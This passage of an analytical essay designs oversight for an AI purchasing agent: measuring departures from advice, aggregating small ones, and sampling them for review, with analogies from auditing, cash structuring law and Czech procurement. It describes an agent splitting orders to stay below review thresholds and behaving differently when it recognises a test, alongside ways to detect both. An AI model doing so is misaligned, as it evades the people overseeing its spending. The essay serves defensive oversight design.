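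An inflation target, however, tells the Bank what result to achieve, not which interest rate to choose. The Bank could follow all its economists' recommendations and still have to write a letter because oil prices rose, or reject them all and avoid writing one by luck. The hospital group could add a trigger based on results, such as a ward having less than two days' supply of saline. This would also reveal bad advice that the agent had followed, but it would miss any departure that had not yet caused trouble.

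### Absolute and percentage distance

The purchasing agent's departures show the same conflict between measures as prison sentences.

| Advice | Agent's decision | Difference in euros | Difference in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes of pens at €4 | 30 boxes | €80 | 200% |
| 100 pallets of saline at €200 | 130 pallets | €6,000 | 30% |
| Ultrasound scanners for €800,000 | Another model for €840,000 | €40,000 | 5% |
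| 50 boxes of gloves at €4 | No gloves | €200 | 100% |
| No relays | Two relays at €90 | €180 | Undefined |

A threshold of €2,500 selects the saline and the scanners, while a threshold of 50% selects the pens and the gloves. The amount in euros better indicates how much money the group could lose, but a very high percentage is more likely to reveal a slip, such as confusing boxes with single items. If the agent orders a hundred times the recommended quantity of something cheap, software could prompt it to confirm the unit without taking up the readers' time.

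A percentage departure can't be calculated when the advice is to buy nothing, because that would mean dividing by zero. Cancelling an order is always a 100% departure, whether the order was for one box or 10,000, which is the same problem the Supreme Court identified with probation. Percentages also treat increases and reductions differently, since doubling an order is a 100% departure and halving it is only 50%.

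The group can avoid much of this by dividing the difference by normal monthly use instead of the recommended quantity. If the hospitals use four relays a month, buying two against advice is a departure of half a month's supply. If they use 500 boxes of gloves a month, not ordering 50 is a departure of a tenth. This method doesn't work when the agent replaces one product with another, because the difference between two types of tubing is not a quantity. For substitutions, the group needs either a threshold based on stakes or a list of those that always require a justification.

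### Distance from an advised range

The purchasing office could recommend a range instead of a single figure. If it advises 90 to 110 pallets of saline, an order of 130 lies 20 pallets outside the range, although it is 30 from the middle. If the office is less certain and advises 70 to 140, the same order is no longer a departure. The agent then has to justify fewer orders when the advice is tentative, without any extra rule.

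The width of the range is useful only if it reflects what the office knows. An overconfident office that advises 98 to 102 pallets would make the agent explain many sensible orders. An office that wants to avoid blame might advise 20 to 300, which would give the agent almost no guidance. The group can compare past ranges with what the hospitals needed. If the office expects its ranges to contain the right quantity 80% of the time but they do so only 50% of the time, they are too narrow. For very wide ranges, the group could copy the American rule and ask for a brief reason even when the agent stays within the range.

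### The weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people use advice often ask them for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then ask for a final answer. They calculate the weight of advice as

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

Suppose the purchasing agent estimates that the hospitals need 140 pallets of saline, then reads the advice to buy 100 and orders 130. The weight of advice is (140 − 130) / (140 − 100) = 0.25, so the advice moved the agent a quarter of the way from its estimate to the recommended amount. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the agent adopted it fully.

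This is a poor measure for deciding which individual departures need a justification. The order of 130 pallets is 30 above the advice whatever the agent's first estimate was, but the weight would have been 0.9 if that estimate had been 400 and about 0.03 if it had been 131. The formula also gives no result when the first estimate equals the advice, and a negative one when the agent moves further away from the advice.

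The weight given to advice is more useful for checking whether the agent considers it at all. An average weight near zero over thousands of orders suggests that the agent ignores the recommendations, though it may already have known everything in them. To calculate the weight, the group needs an estimate that the agent made before seeing the advice. The ordering system could withhold each recommendation until the agent records its estimate, or the group could run a copy of the agent without the recommendation, which is impossible with a human buyer.

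### Expected loss on the adviser's figures

Another measure is how much the adviser would expect the group to lose from the departure. Suppose the 30 extra pallets of saline will expire if nobody needs them, wasting €6,000. The purchasing office estimates a 5% chance that they will prevent a shortage costing €48,000. By its estimate, the expected loss from ordering them is 0.95 × 6,000 − 0.05 × 48,000 = €3,300.

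The agent may have ordered them because it estimates a 20% chance of a shortage. By its own figures, the group gains €4,800 on average. Since the agent's own figures nearly always show a gain, the threshold has to use the adviser's figures. An adviser that recommends the option it considers best will expect a loss from any other option.

By this calculation, the extra saline is worth buying if the chance of a shortage is above one in nine, or about 11%. So a reader only needs to judge whether the evidence supports a chance above that threshold, not whether 5% or 20% is exactly right.

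This measure works for advice to buy nothing and for a choice between two products, since the consequences of both can be expressed in euros. But it requires advisers to state probabilities and costs, which a standing recommendation may not include. If the office's figures are out of date, the measure will be wrong in the same way as the advice.

### Differences between patterns of choice

Single departures can look unremarkable even when the agent's choices as a whole differ clearly from the advice. Suppose the purchasing office recommends syringe supplier A in 95% of cases and supplier B in 5%, while the agent chooses A in 80% and B in 20%. A standard measure of the difference between two such patterns is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each option, it multiplies the agent's share by the natural logarithm of the agent's share divided by the adviser's share, and then adds the results:

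0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.95) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) ≈ 0.14 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence measures how quickly evidence of a difference builds up. Over 50 orders, it comes to about 7 nats, so a typical run of 50 orders by this agent is about *e*⁷, or 1,100, times more likely under the agent's 80/20 pattern than under the office's 95/5 pattern.

The measure does not identify which orders differ from the advice. If the agent also chose supplier B for 5% of orders, but always for the wrong ones, the divergence would be zero even though one order in ten departed from the advice. The divergence becomes infinite if the agent buys even once from a supplier that the office never recommends. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count. The comparison is also unfair if the two sets of orders come from different hospitals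 or periods, since their needs may differ.

### Yes-or-no advice, and how sure the adviser is

When the purchasing office advises whether to renew a contract, the agent can only agree or disagree. Every departure is then the largest one possible, so distance cannot separate major departures from minor ones, but the adviser's confidence can. Suppose that renewing wrongly and refusing wrongly would each cost €10,000 more than the right choice. If the office is 55% sure that the group should renew, it expects a refusal to cost 0.55 × 10,000 − 0.45 × 10,000 = €1,000. If it is 95% sure, it expects a refusal to cost €9,000. With a threshold of €2,500, the agent would have to justify a refusal only in the second case.

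An office that wanted more control over the agent could claim to be 99% sure of everything, so the group would have to check how often the office's confident advice turned out to be right and adjust the office's stated confidence to match.

The basis of the advice matters, as does the adviser's confidence in it. The US Supreme Court noted in *Gall* that most of the guidelines drew on evidence from thousands of sentences, but that the Commission had based the drug guidelines on minimum sentences set by Congress. In another case that day, the Court allowed a judge to depart from the crack guidelines because he disagreed with their policy of treating a given amount of crack as severely as a hundred times as much powder cocaine. The purchasing office could likewise mark whether a recommendation rests on delivery records, a pharmacist's judgement or a habit that nobody has reviewed. A departure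 from an old habit needs less explanation than an equally large departure from the delivery records.

### Advisers who disagree

Suppose the purchasing office recommends 400 infusion sets and a pharmacist recommends 600. An order of 500 matches the average, but neither adviser recommended it. It departs from the nearest recommendation by 100 sets. Every order departs from the furthest recommendation by at least 100 sets, so a threshold below 100 would require the agent to justify any order. Measuring from the nearest recommendation is more practical, but it lets the agent choose the adviser that suits it, so the log entry should record both recommendations.

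With more advisers, the group can compare the agent's departure with how much the advisers disagree with each other. In the following example, both groups of five advisers recommend 100 pallets on average, and the agent orders 130.

| Recommendations | Typical distance from the average | Agent's departure divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 98, 100, 102, 105 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| 40, 70, 100, 130, 160 | 42.4 | 0.7 |

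The typical distance is the standard deviation, which gives more weight to recommendations far from the average. In the first row, the agent has gone well beyond any adviser's recommendation, while in the second it has taken one adviser's recommendation.

Close agreement is strong evidence only if the advisers reached their views independently. Five copies of the same AI model, reading the same delivery records, would probably agree closely even if the records were wrong. The group could count them as one adviser, but then it would need another way to judge how certain that adviser was.

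### Whether a large but harmless departure needs a justification

Ordering 30 boxes of pens instead of 10 is a 200% departure with €80 at stake. The argument against requiring a justification is that reading one costs €25 and can save very little. If 5,000 of the agent's monthly departures were large in percentage terms but involved less than €100 each, reading their justifications would take up five-sixths of the group's reading capacity. Many of these departures would turn out to be arbitrary choices or the result of the purchasing office not updating a quantity.

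The argument for requiring a justification when an agent buys too many pens is that the same cause may also affect more important orders. The agent may have misread the number of items per box in a new catalogue, and might soon make the same mistake with an anaesthetic. Measuring distance from the advice also helps catch departures that the agent wrongly considers harmless. An agent that doesn't know what a cheap part is for will underestimate the stakes of leaving it out, but its order will still visibly differ from the advice.

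The reasons for large departures can also help the adviser improve. According to Deuschle, the Sentencing Commission asked Congress to require stronger reasons for larger variances, partly because those reasons would help it develop the guidelines. He objects that this would revive the test that the Supreme Court had rejected, and that the Commission could get the information by changing its form. Similarly, instead of requiring stronger reasons, the purchasing office could ask the agent for a monthly list of the recommendations it considers most mistaken.

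The value of early warning depends on how often large but harmless departures are signs of a wider fault. Suppose a reading costs €25, correcting a fault saves €20,000, and readers notice half of the signs. If one departure in 500 is a sign, a reading saves €20 on average, which is less than it costs. At one in 200, it saves €50 on average and is worth the cost. The value falls quickly if the agent repeats the same departure.

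On balance, the group should not require a justification for every large but harmless departure. It could require one the first time the agent departs far from the advice on a type of product, and another when its pattern of choices for that product clearly changes. The case for requiring these justifications depends on whether strange decisions about pens predict bad decisions about drugs. The group can test this on past orders by checking whether the agent made serious mistakes more often in the months after it had departed furthest from the advice on cheap supplies. If it didn't, the group can log departures on cheap supplies without requiring a justification.

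## Small departures that add up, and splitting to stay below the threshold

Suppose the purchasing office recommends one brand of surgical drape, and the purchasing agent places 4,000 orders for a cheaper substitute in one month. If the substitute turns out to be unsuitable, each order costs the hospital group €600 more than following the advice would have. The agent doesn't have to justify any of the orders, because €600 is far below the €2,500 cut-off, even though together they put €2.4 million at stake.

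This can happen without any intention to avoid the threshold. Human buyers at a dozen hospitals would probably disagree about whether the substitute was good enough, and some would change their minds. An AI agent that applies the same rule to the same facts will usually reach the same conclusion until the price, the stock or its instructions change. In effect, it decided once to depart from the advice and then acted on that decision 4,000 times.

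### Mistakes that share a cause

Whether the orders can all go wrong together matters most. The table compares 4,000 separate decisions with a single rule that decides all 4,000 orders. As before, the chance of a mistake is 2%, and a reader notices half of all mistakes.

| | 4,000 separate decisions | One rule for all 4,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | €48,000 | €48,000 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | €5,300 | €336,000 |
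| Chance of losing the whole €2.4 million | practically zero | 2% |
| Average saving from one reading before the first order | €6 | €24,000 |

The group can be fairly sure of losing about €48,000 if the decisions are separate, whereas with a single rule it will probably lose nothing but has a 1 in 50 chance of losing everything at stake. A reader who notices that the rule is wrong can stop all the orders at once, so one reading is worth much more with a single rule.

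Adding up stakes therefore makes most sense for departures that share a cause. The total can even understate their combined stakes. If the recommended supplier gives a volume discount, no single order for the substitute loses the group that discount, but 4,000 of them might.

Treating the orders as one departure also saves reading time. Four thousand separate justifications would take up two-thirds of the readers' monthly capacity. If the agent's 60,000 monthly departures came from 3,000 rules, the ten readers could spend half an hour on the justification for every rule.

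### How auditors add up small errors

Auditors have long had to deal with errors that matter only in combination. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), an error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of €20 million, an auditor might start from a threshold of 5% of that profit, or €1 million. But an auditor who looked only for errors above €1 million could miss four errors of €300,000 each, which total €1.2 million.

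The auditor therefore plans the work around a lower amount, called performance materiality, to reduce "aggregation risk", the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the €1 million. If this amount is €700,000, the tests have to be fine enough to find smaller errors, and there is some margin for those they miss. The standard gives no formula for the margin, which depends on the auditor's judgement and on what earlier audits found.

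The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires the auditor to keep a running list of the errors they find, leaving out only those that are "clearly trivial", which is a much stricter test than "not material". A clearly trivial error is of a wholly different, smaller order of magnitude than a material one, and is inconsequential even when added to others like it. The auditor must list an error if there is any doubt about whether it is clearly trivial.

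The auditor asks management to correct everything on the list and, if it refuses, finds out why. The auditor then decides whether the remaining errors are material, individually or together. If the total comes close to the limit during the audit, the auditor must consider changing the audit plan, because undetected errors may already have taken the true total over the limit.

If an error comes from a valuation method that the company has used widely, the Financial Reporting Council treats it as evidence that there may be others, and the auditor can ask management to examine every transaction of that kind. The drapes case is very similar, because one wrong conclusion about a product affects every order for it.

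### A running account for each purpose

The hospital group could keep a running total of the stakes of all departures that serve the same purpose, such as draping patients for surgery. If the limit is €100,000 per purpose per month, the 167th drape order brings the total to €100,200, and the agent then has to justify the whole practice. If the orders arrive evenly, this happens on the second day of the month. If the readers take two days to reach the justification, the agent places another 267 orders in the meantime, with €160,000 at stake. The readers should therefore review justifications for ongoing practices first.

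The limit should leave a margin for error, as performance materiality does. Suppose the finance director would want to know about any purpose with €130,000 at stake, and past checks show that a fifth of the stakes are recorded under the wrong purpose. If an account shows €100,000, the true total is then probably about €125,000, so a limit of €100,000 is about right.

The €100,000 limit is generous by the cost rule, since five more drape orders would exceed the €2,500 cut-off. An agent that knows it is about to adopt a new rule should therefore justify the rule at the first order and estimate how many orders will follow. The account is for rules that the agent doesn't announce or uses far more often than it expected.

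An auditor needs a "clearly trivial" line because recording tiny errors takes time. The ordering system can add up €2 departures as easily as €2,000 ones, so the hospital group hardly needs such a line. If it wants one anyway, it should consider the number of departures when setting it. If all 60,000 monthly departures were just under €5, a €5 line would leave out almost €300,000 a month.

Several other details of the auditing rules are useful here:

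- Emptying the account every month would let the agent put €90,000 at stake each month, or over €1 million a year, without a justification. Auditors know this problem too, because small errors left over from earlier years can have a material effect in the current one. A second account covering the last twelve months, with a limit of €500,000, would catch the practice in its sixth month.
- Departures in opposite directions shouldn't cancel out. If a company overstates its revenue by a material amount, its accounts are wrong even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit unchanged. Likewise, an agent that orders too many gloves for one hospital and too few for another has made two mistakes.
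- Auditors may report a large number of small errors as a count and a total. "4,000 orders, €2.4 million" would tell a finance director more than 4,000 log entries.

Some departures have a combined effect that can't be measured in money. The agent might change the connector on one type of tubing, the colour of a syringe label and the shape of an infusion bag. Each change could be harmless alone, but together they might lead a nurse to connect the wrong line. Auditors also face errors that they can't add up but must still judge together. A pharmacist in the hospital group should therefore regularly see a list of all the substitutions on each ward.

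Once the agent has justified a practice, it shouldn't have to do so again at every further €100,000. That would mean 24 justifications for the drapes, compared with five if the limit doubles after each one.

The comparison with auditing is imperfect because an auditor mostly adds up errors that have already occurred, while the hospital group adds up what it could lose if its agent is wrong. The €2.4 million is a reason to read the justification, but it shouldn't be budgeted as an expected loss.

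### Splitting cash deposits

An agent can also divide one departure into several so that each falls below the threshold. It can do this without anything like a plan to deceive. If developers rate an agent lower whenever a departure draws questions, training will favour smaller orders, because they draw fewer questions. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, includes splitting among the failures it tests for. Most of the evidence on splitting, however, comes from people and institutions.

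American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 might therefore deposit $9,000 at each of three branches to avoid a report. The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* prevents this by treating all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. If the bank knows that several transactions are by or on behalf of the same person, it must separately total the cash paid in and the cash taken out on one business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

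But someone who pays in $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday stays under the limit every day. Adding up deposits over a longer period would catch this, but it would also catch a shopkeeper who banks $4,000 of takings every evening. American law makes splitting deposits to avoid a report a separate offence, called structuring. govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, to cause or try to cause a bank not to file a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

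The rule for adding up one day's cash applies regardless of motive because the only consequence is a report, but motive matters for the offence of splitting cash to stay below the threshold because that can lead to prison. The hospital group could likewise add up related departures automatically, but take powers away from the agent only if there is evidence that it was avoiding the threshold.

The $10,000 threshold has not changed for over 50 years. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a letter from American lawmakers asking for a higher one. The lawmakers say there were about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025 and cite a finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The U.S. Congress' proposed *STREAMLINE Act* would raise the threshold to $30,000. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the threshold was still $10,000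 in September 2026, but the Treasury was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank has known its customers.

A higher threshold would reduce the number of unread reports, but it would also make splitting easier. A person with $90,000 in cash now needs at least nine deposits on separate days to avoid a report. With a threshold of $30,000, three would be enough. A lower threshold doesn't end splitting. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, some businesses that handle money transfers and currency exchange must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

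The hospital group can catch splitting much more easily than a bank can. A bank only has to combine transactions that it knows belong together, and its customers can go to another bank. For casinos, this knowledge includes what employees learn by examining the casino's books and logs, under the rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*. The hospital group's ordering system can examine every order as the agent places it. But splitting takes a person time and trips to the bank, while an AI agent can place ten orders almost as easily as one.

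### Bogs, forests and other projects in parts

EU law requires an environmental assessment of projects likely to significantly affect the environment. For some kinds of project, it lets governments set thresholds. Ireland set them by area for work such as planting forests and extracting peat. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. The thresholds took account of a project's size but not its nature or location, and Ireland had left developers able to avoid an assessment by splitting their projects.

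Suppose the threshold is 50 hectares and five neighbouring landowners each extract peat from 40. Nobody has split a project, but 200 hectares of bog are lost without an assessment. The Court's reasoning also covers this case, since it held that governments must not ignore cumulative effects if doing so lets a whole class of projects escape assessment. It made the government that sets the threshold responsible for this. Likewise, if the purchasing agent's small departures add up to a large one that nobody examines, the hospital group has chosen a bad threshold, whatever the agent intended.

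A planning authority can see on a map which sites are next to each other. The hospital group has no equivalent for purchases, so it has to decide which orders are related closely enough to count together.

### Czech contracts just below the line

Until July 2006, Czech public bodies had to let any interested firm compete for contracts covered by the procurement law. A reform then allowed officials to invite at least five firms of their choice instead, if they had set the contract's anticipated value below a threshold, which for construction was 20 million crowns (about $1 million). Engineers estimated the value from standard costs, but these were neither strictly binding nor enforced, and firms could bid more than the anticipated value. An official who wanted to choose the bidders could therefore lower the estimate to below the threshold.

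Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied whether officials did this. Palguta (2016) gives a longer account of the method and the data, which cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Palguta and Pertold counted the contracts after the reform in bands 250,000 crowns wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out contracts less than 750,000 crowns below the threshold. The curve shows roughly how many contracts there would have been in that range if the threshold had made no difference.

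| Type of contract | Contracts analysed | Excess just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8,830 | 581 |
| Services | 6,357 | 501 |
| Goods | 5,228 | 282 |

The excess of 1,364 contracts is about 11% of all those that officials awarded through the new procedure. Some of these contracts might be just below the thresholds only because officials like round numbers and the thresholds are round. To allow for this, Palguta and Pertold also compared the same bands before and after the reform, assuming that rounding habits stayed the same. This comparison gave lower estimates, but contracts still bunched below the thresholds. The bunching was weakest for goods. Goods such as computers have market prices that anyone can look up, which makes it harder to shift their value.

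Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to a firm with anonymous owners. Czech law allowed some companies to issue unregistered shares that belonged to whoever held them, so an official could secretly own part of a bidder. Just below the thresholds, these firms also received higher prices relative to the anticipated value than firms with traceable owners. In a related study of more than 15,300 tenders, Palguta found that the winners of manipulated tenders faced fewer rival bidders.

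This doesn't establish that taxpayers lost overall, because the data don't cover the quality of the work, later changes to the contracts or the cost of running the tenders. The ability to choose bidders can help a competent official. Palguta cites Italian research that found more flexible procedures sped up procurement without worsening the results. Officials also differ in how they respond to a threshold. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation of Italian public works contracts by administrations under appointed officials, but not by those under elected ones.

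The Czech figures apply only partly to AI agents. An agent has no secret shares in a supplier, though its training may make it avoid questions. The officials may also have understated the value of whole projects more often than they divided them, and the counts can't distinguish the two. An official who divides a project has to run two tenders. Splitting is much less work for an agent, so it could be more common among agents than among officials.

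### Which departures to count as one

The hospital group can counter splitting by adding the pieces together, but it first has to decide what counts as the same departure. The table shows how three ways of grouping work in four invented cases, all within one month.

| Departures | Combined by purpose? | Combined by supplier? | Combined by cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two €2,400 orders for tubing from one supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
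| Two €2,400 orders for tubing from different suppliers | Yes | No | Yes |
| One faulty price comparison affecting 300 products | No | No | Yes |
| 8,000 unrelated orders from one wholesaler | No | Yes | No |

American law groups some payments by purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a business to add together cash instalments for one sale or for related sales, so a customer can't avoid a report by paying $6,000 twice for the same boat. But the hospital group would have to define its purposes. A purpose as broad as "patient care" would include nearly everything, and with one as specific as "narrow tubing for ward 6" the agent could split an order between wards. The agent shouldn't choose the labels, because it could spread one practice over several of them. The group could instead use the product codes in its catalogue.

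Grouping by supplier reveals whether the agent is shifting a lot of business to one company, even if the products have nothing in common. But it produces false alarms when the supplier is a large wholesaler. For example, 8,000 unrelated orders with average stakes of €50 add up to €400,000. The agent would have to justify them every month, and its only truthful explanation would be that it had many different reasons. An agent that wanted to avoid justifying its orders could also split them between two suppliers, perhaps with the same owner.

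Both kinds of grouping need a time limit, but any fixed limit gives the agent a reason to wait until it has passed. The American reporting rule for people who carry cash across the border normally applies when the amounts total more than $10,000 in one calendar day. If the purpose is to evade the rule, however, the amounts can be added up over "one or more days", according to BankersOnline's *Part 1010*. The hospital group could likewise use a month for routine accounts and look further back when it suspects splitting.

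Grouping by common cause fits software best and is the only method in the table that gets all four cases right. It is also the hardest to carry out, because an invoice doesn't show why the agent departed from advice. The agent could give the same label to every departure that follows from the same rule. But an agent that is splitting departures to stay below the threshold could give 4,000 different reasons for 4,000 orders, and so could an honest agent that words its reasons slightly differently each time.

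The hospital group can look for common causes without relying on the agent's labels. It can change one fact, rerun past orders through a copy of the agent and see which departures disappear. If correcting the drape's price in the catalogue makes all 4,000 departures disappear, they share a cause, even if the agent explained them in different ways. Testing every fact in the catalogue would take a lot of computing, so the group would probably test only the facts behind its fastest-growing accounts.

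Grouping by cause becomes meaningless if it is taken too far. The same AI model makes all 60,000 departures, so in one sense they all have the same cause. A practical limit is to group departures only if a reader could correct them all by changing one thing, such as a price, a delivery time or an instruction.

If an agent is so powerful that nobody can overrule it, outsiders can't run such tests without its cooperation. They may see thousands of small actions without knowing which belong together. Such an agent would have to state the rule it will follow before it first acts, and let others check its later actions against that rule.

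### Counting subagents as one

An AI agent can hand parts of its work to subagents, other AI agents that it starts and instructs. If ten subagents each had their own account with a limit of €100,000, they could together risk €900,000 for the same purpose without a justification. All ten should therefore share the account of the agent that started them, as the branches of an American bank count as one institution.

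It is sometimes unclear whose actions should be counted together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* (2012) responds to institutions that asked when to combine the cash transactions of businesses with a common owner. An earlier ruling had concerned a person who owned three companies with separate tax numbers and accounts but routinely used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. For AI agents, a shared budget, memory or set of instructions could likewise be a sign that they are acting as one.

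This approach misses agents that make the same mistake independently. Two hospitals might run copies of the same model that have no contact with each other, and both might reject the recommended drape because of the same catalogue error. Only grouping by cause would combine their orders. The opposite problem arises when one agent starts 500 subagents for 500 unrelated tasks. Their shared accounts should still be separate for each purpose, or they would constantly exceed the limit.

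None of this can be applied unless the ordering system records which agent started each subagent. If subagents can place orders under a general hospital login, nobody will be able to trace the orders back to the agent that started them.

### Looking for a pile-up

The method from the Czech study also works on the purchasing agent's log. Suppose that, judging by the neighbouring bands, about 440 departures a month should have stakes between €2,250 and €2,500, but the log contains 640. If the departures are independent, such a count typically varies by about √440, or 21, so an excess of 200 is very unlikely to be chance.

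The number and size of the departures missing above the €2,500 line suggest what the agent did. If it trimmed or understated 200 larger departures, about 200 should be missing somewhere above the line. If it created 200 smaller departures by splitting ones of €4,800 in half, only about 100 should be missing, near €4,800.

A pile-up doesn't show which departures caused it. Reading all 640 would cost €16,000, so it makes more sense to start with those that closely match another, such as two orders for the same product on the same day. Suppliers can also cause a pile-up by pricing goods at €2,499. The hospital group can test for this by setting the cut-off at €2,000 for some product types and €3,000 for others. If the pile-ups move with the cut-offs, prices aren't the explanation.

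The test cannot detect an agent that splits unevenly. If the agent divides a departure of €4,800 into orders with stakes of €1,730, €1,410 and €1,660, none falls just below €2,500. The test also requires many orders. Four scanner contracts a year are too few to form a visible cluster, even if the agent has split every one of them.

American prosecutors have to prove a person's purpose from circumstances, but the hospital group can test why an agent split an individual order by giving a copy of the agent the same decision with a different cut-off. If the copy splits the €4,800 order when the cut-off is €2,500 but leaves it whole when the cut-off is €5,000, the cut-off caused the split. The group should repeat the test several times, since an agent's choices can vary from run to run. A test that finds no effect is weaker evidence, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

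### Blurring the line

An agent can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. The ordering system could draw a new threshold at random for each departure, anywhere between €1,500 and €3,500, and tell the agent whether it must justify the departure only after it has placed the order. A departure of €4,800 would always need a justification. If the agent split it into two halves of €2,400, each half would have a 45% chance of needing one, so the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. With a fixed threshold of €2,500, neither half would need one.

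An imprecise threshold costs the group little. At stakes of €1,500, a reading costs €25 and saves €15 on average, a net loss of €10. At €3,500, skipping the reading saves €25 but forgoes €35, also a net loss of €10. The loss is smaller for amounts in between.

However, the agent can still split the departure into four orders of €1,200, which are below the lowest possible cut-off. Requiring justification for each departure with a probability proportional to its value would close this gap. A random cut-off is also harder to explain to the people who rely on the rule. If the agent hasn't justified a €3,000 departure, they can't tell whether it broke the rule or got a high cut-off, unless the system logs every draw in a record the agent can't alter.

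### Honest work in small steps

Many orders that look like pieces of a larger one are reasonable. A ward may order every week because it has little storage space and sterile goods expire. A cautious agent may also try new tubing on one ward before ordering it for the next. In the log, such orders look the same as a large departure that an agent has split into ten small orders.

When deliberate splits are rare, even a fairly good test for splitting will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital group's software examines 2,000 series of related orders a month, and 20 of them are deliberate splits. If it flags 90% of the splits and 5% of the honest series, it flags 18 splits and 99 honest series, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

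That is acceptable if an alarm only requires the agent to write a justification. Reading all 117 would cost €2,925 a month. The software should not penalise the agent for every alarm, because the agent could learn to avoid small trials and order new tubing for every hospital at once. For penalties, the group should use the same test with a different cut-off. An honest agent will usually pass it, because its reasons for ordering in small amounts are unrelated to the threshold.

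The agent can also prevent many false alarms by announcing a plan before the first step. For the tubing, it might write that it will start with one ward and extend the trial to eleven more if there are no leaks within four weeks, with €30,000 at stake in total. The readers examine one justification, and the ordering system checks each later order against the plan. If the agent extends the trial after a leak, or puts more than €30,000 at stake, it has departed from its own plan and must give the readers a new justification.

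## Reviewing a sample of the departures below the threshold

Some bad departures will stay below the cut-off however the hospital group combines related orders, and no rule requires anyone to read them. The group has set aside 2,000 of its 6,000 monthly readings for random checks of departures below the cut-off. Suppose it has raised the cut-off to €10,000 because it is short of readers. The other 4,000 readings cover the departures above the cut-off, which leaves 56,000 below it, with a total of €28 million at stake, or an average of €500 each.

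The random checks cost more than they save by catching mistakes. Reading a departure with average stakes costs €25 and saves €5, so 2,000 readings a month cost €50,000 and save €10,000. The group pays the €40,000 difference to estimate what the cut-off misses and to give every departure, however small, a chance of being read.

### What 2,000 readings can show

If every departure is equally likely to be selected, the chance of selection is 2,000 / 56,000, or 3.6%. At the error rate of 2% used so far, the sample contains about 40 serious mistakes, and the readers notice about 20. Each mistake in the sample represents 28 among all 56,000 departures, and the readers miss half, so the group multiplies 20 by 56 and estimates 1,120 serious mistakes below the cut-off. Because the sample is random, the 95% range for this estimate is about 680 to 1,730.

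Some failures are much rarer, such as an order for which the agent had no defensible reason at all. If the readers find no such order among the 2,000, there may still be some among the other 54,000. When a share *x* of all departures is unjustified, the chance of finding none in the sample is

(1 − *x*)^2,000.

This probability falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The group can therefore be 95% confident that at most 84 of the 56,000 departures are unjustified. That assumes the readers catch every unjustified departure in the sample. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 168.

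The percentage bound depends on how many departures the group reads and hardly at all on the total number. If the agent's work grew tenfold, reading 2,000 departures and finding no problems would still give a bound of 0.15%, but that would now mean 840 departures.

If there are exactly 20 unjustified departures in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^20, or about 52%, and the chance that a reader notices at least one is about 30%. To include at least one with 95% certainty, the group would have to read about 7,800 departures, more than its ten readers could examine in a month even if they did nothing else. But if 20 such departures happen every month, the chance that a reader notices at least one within a year is about 99%.

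### One disaster among 56,000

Sampling protects very little against a single departure that closes an intensive care unit. There is a 3.6% chance that a reader sees the departure and a 1.8% chance that the reader notices the problem. The group would have to read 53,200 departures to raise the chance of seeing it to 95%, and even then the reader might get to it after the unit had closed.

A departure with stakes that high belongs above the cut-off, so if it falls below, someone has underestimated the stakes. The group has to prevent such cases in other ways, such as a threshold for the worst plausible loss, a list of products that always need a justification, or software that blocks the order.

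Sampling can still reveal the habit that leads to a disaster before the disaster happens, unless the cause is a one-off mistake. Suppose the agent misjudges spare parts for ventilators 100 times a month, and only one such mistake in 1,000 does serious harm. A reader has about an 84% chance of noticing at least one of the harmless mistakes within a month. The group can then correct the habit, probably long before the harmful case.

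### Drawing in proportion to value

If every departure has the same chance of selection, most of the sample will be small purchases such as gloves and pens. Auditors often use monetary-unit sampling instead, which gives every unit of money in the accounts the same chance of selection. They select some of these units and examine the items they belong to. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains that an item of $1,000 is therefore four times as likely to be selected as one of $250. Negative amounts count by their absolute size, so an agent's departures could likewise be weighted by size, whether it bought too much or too little.

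For the hospital group, €28 million divided by 2,000 readings is €14,000 at stake per reading. A departure with €7,000 at stake has a 50% chance of selection, and one with €70 has a 0.5% chance.

*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, calls one sample more efficient than another if it achieves the same objectives with fewer items. Value-weighted sampling can be much more efficient for catching costly mistakes, for example when 54,000 of the departures have €300 at stake and the other 2,000 have €5,900.

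| | Equal chances | Value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of €300 departures | 1,929 | 1,157 |
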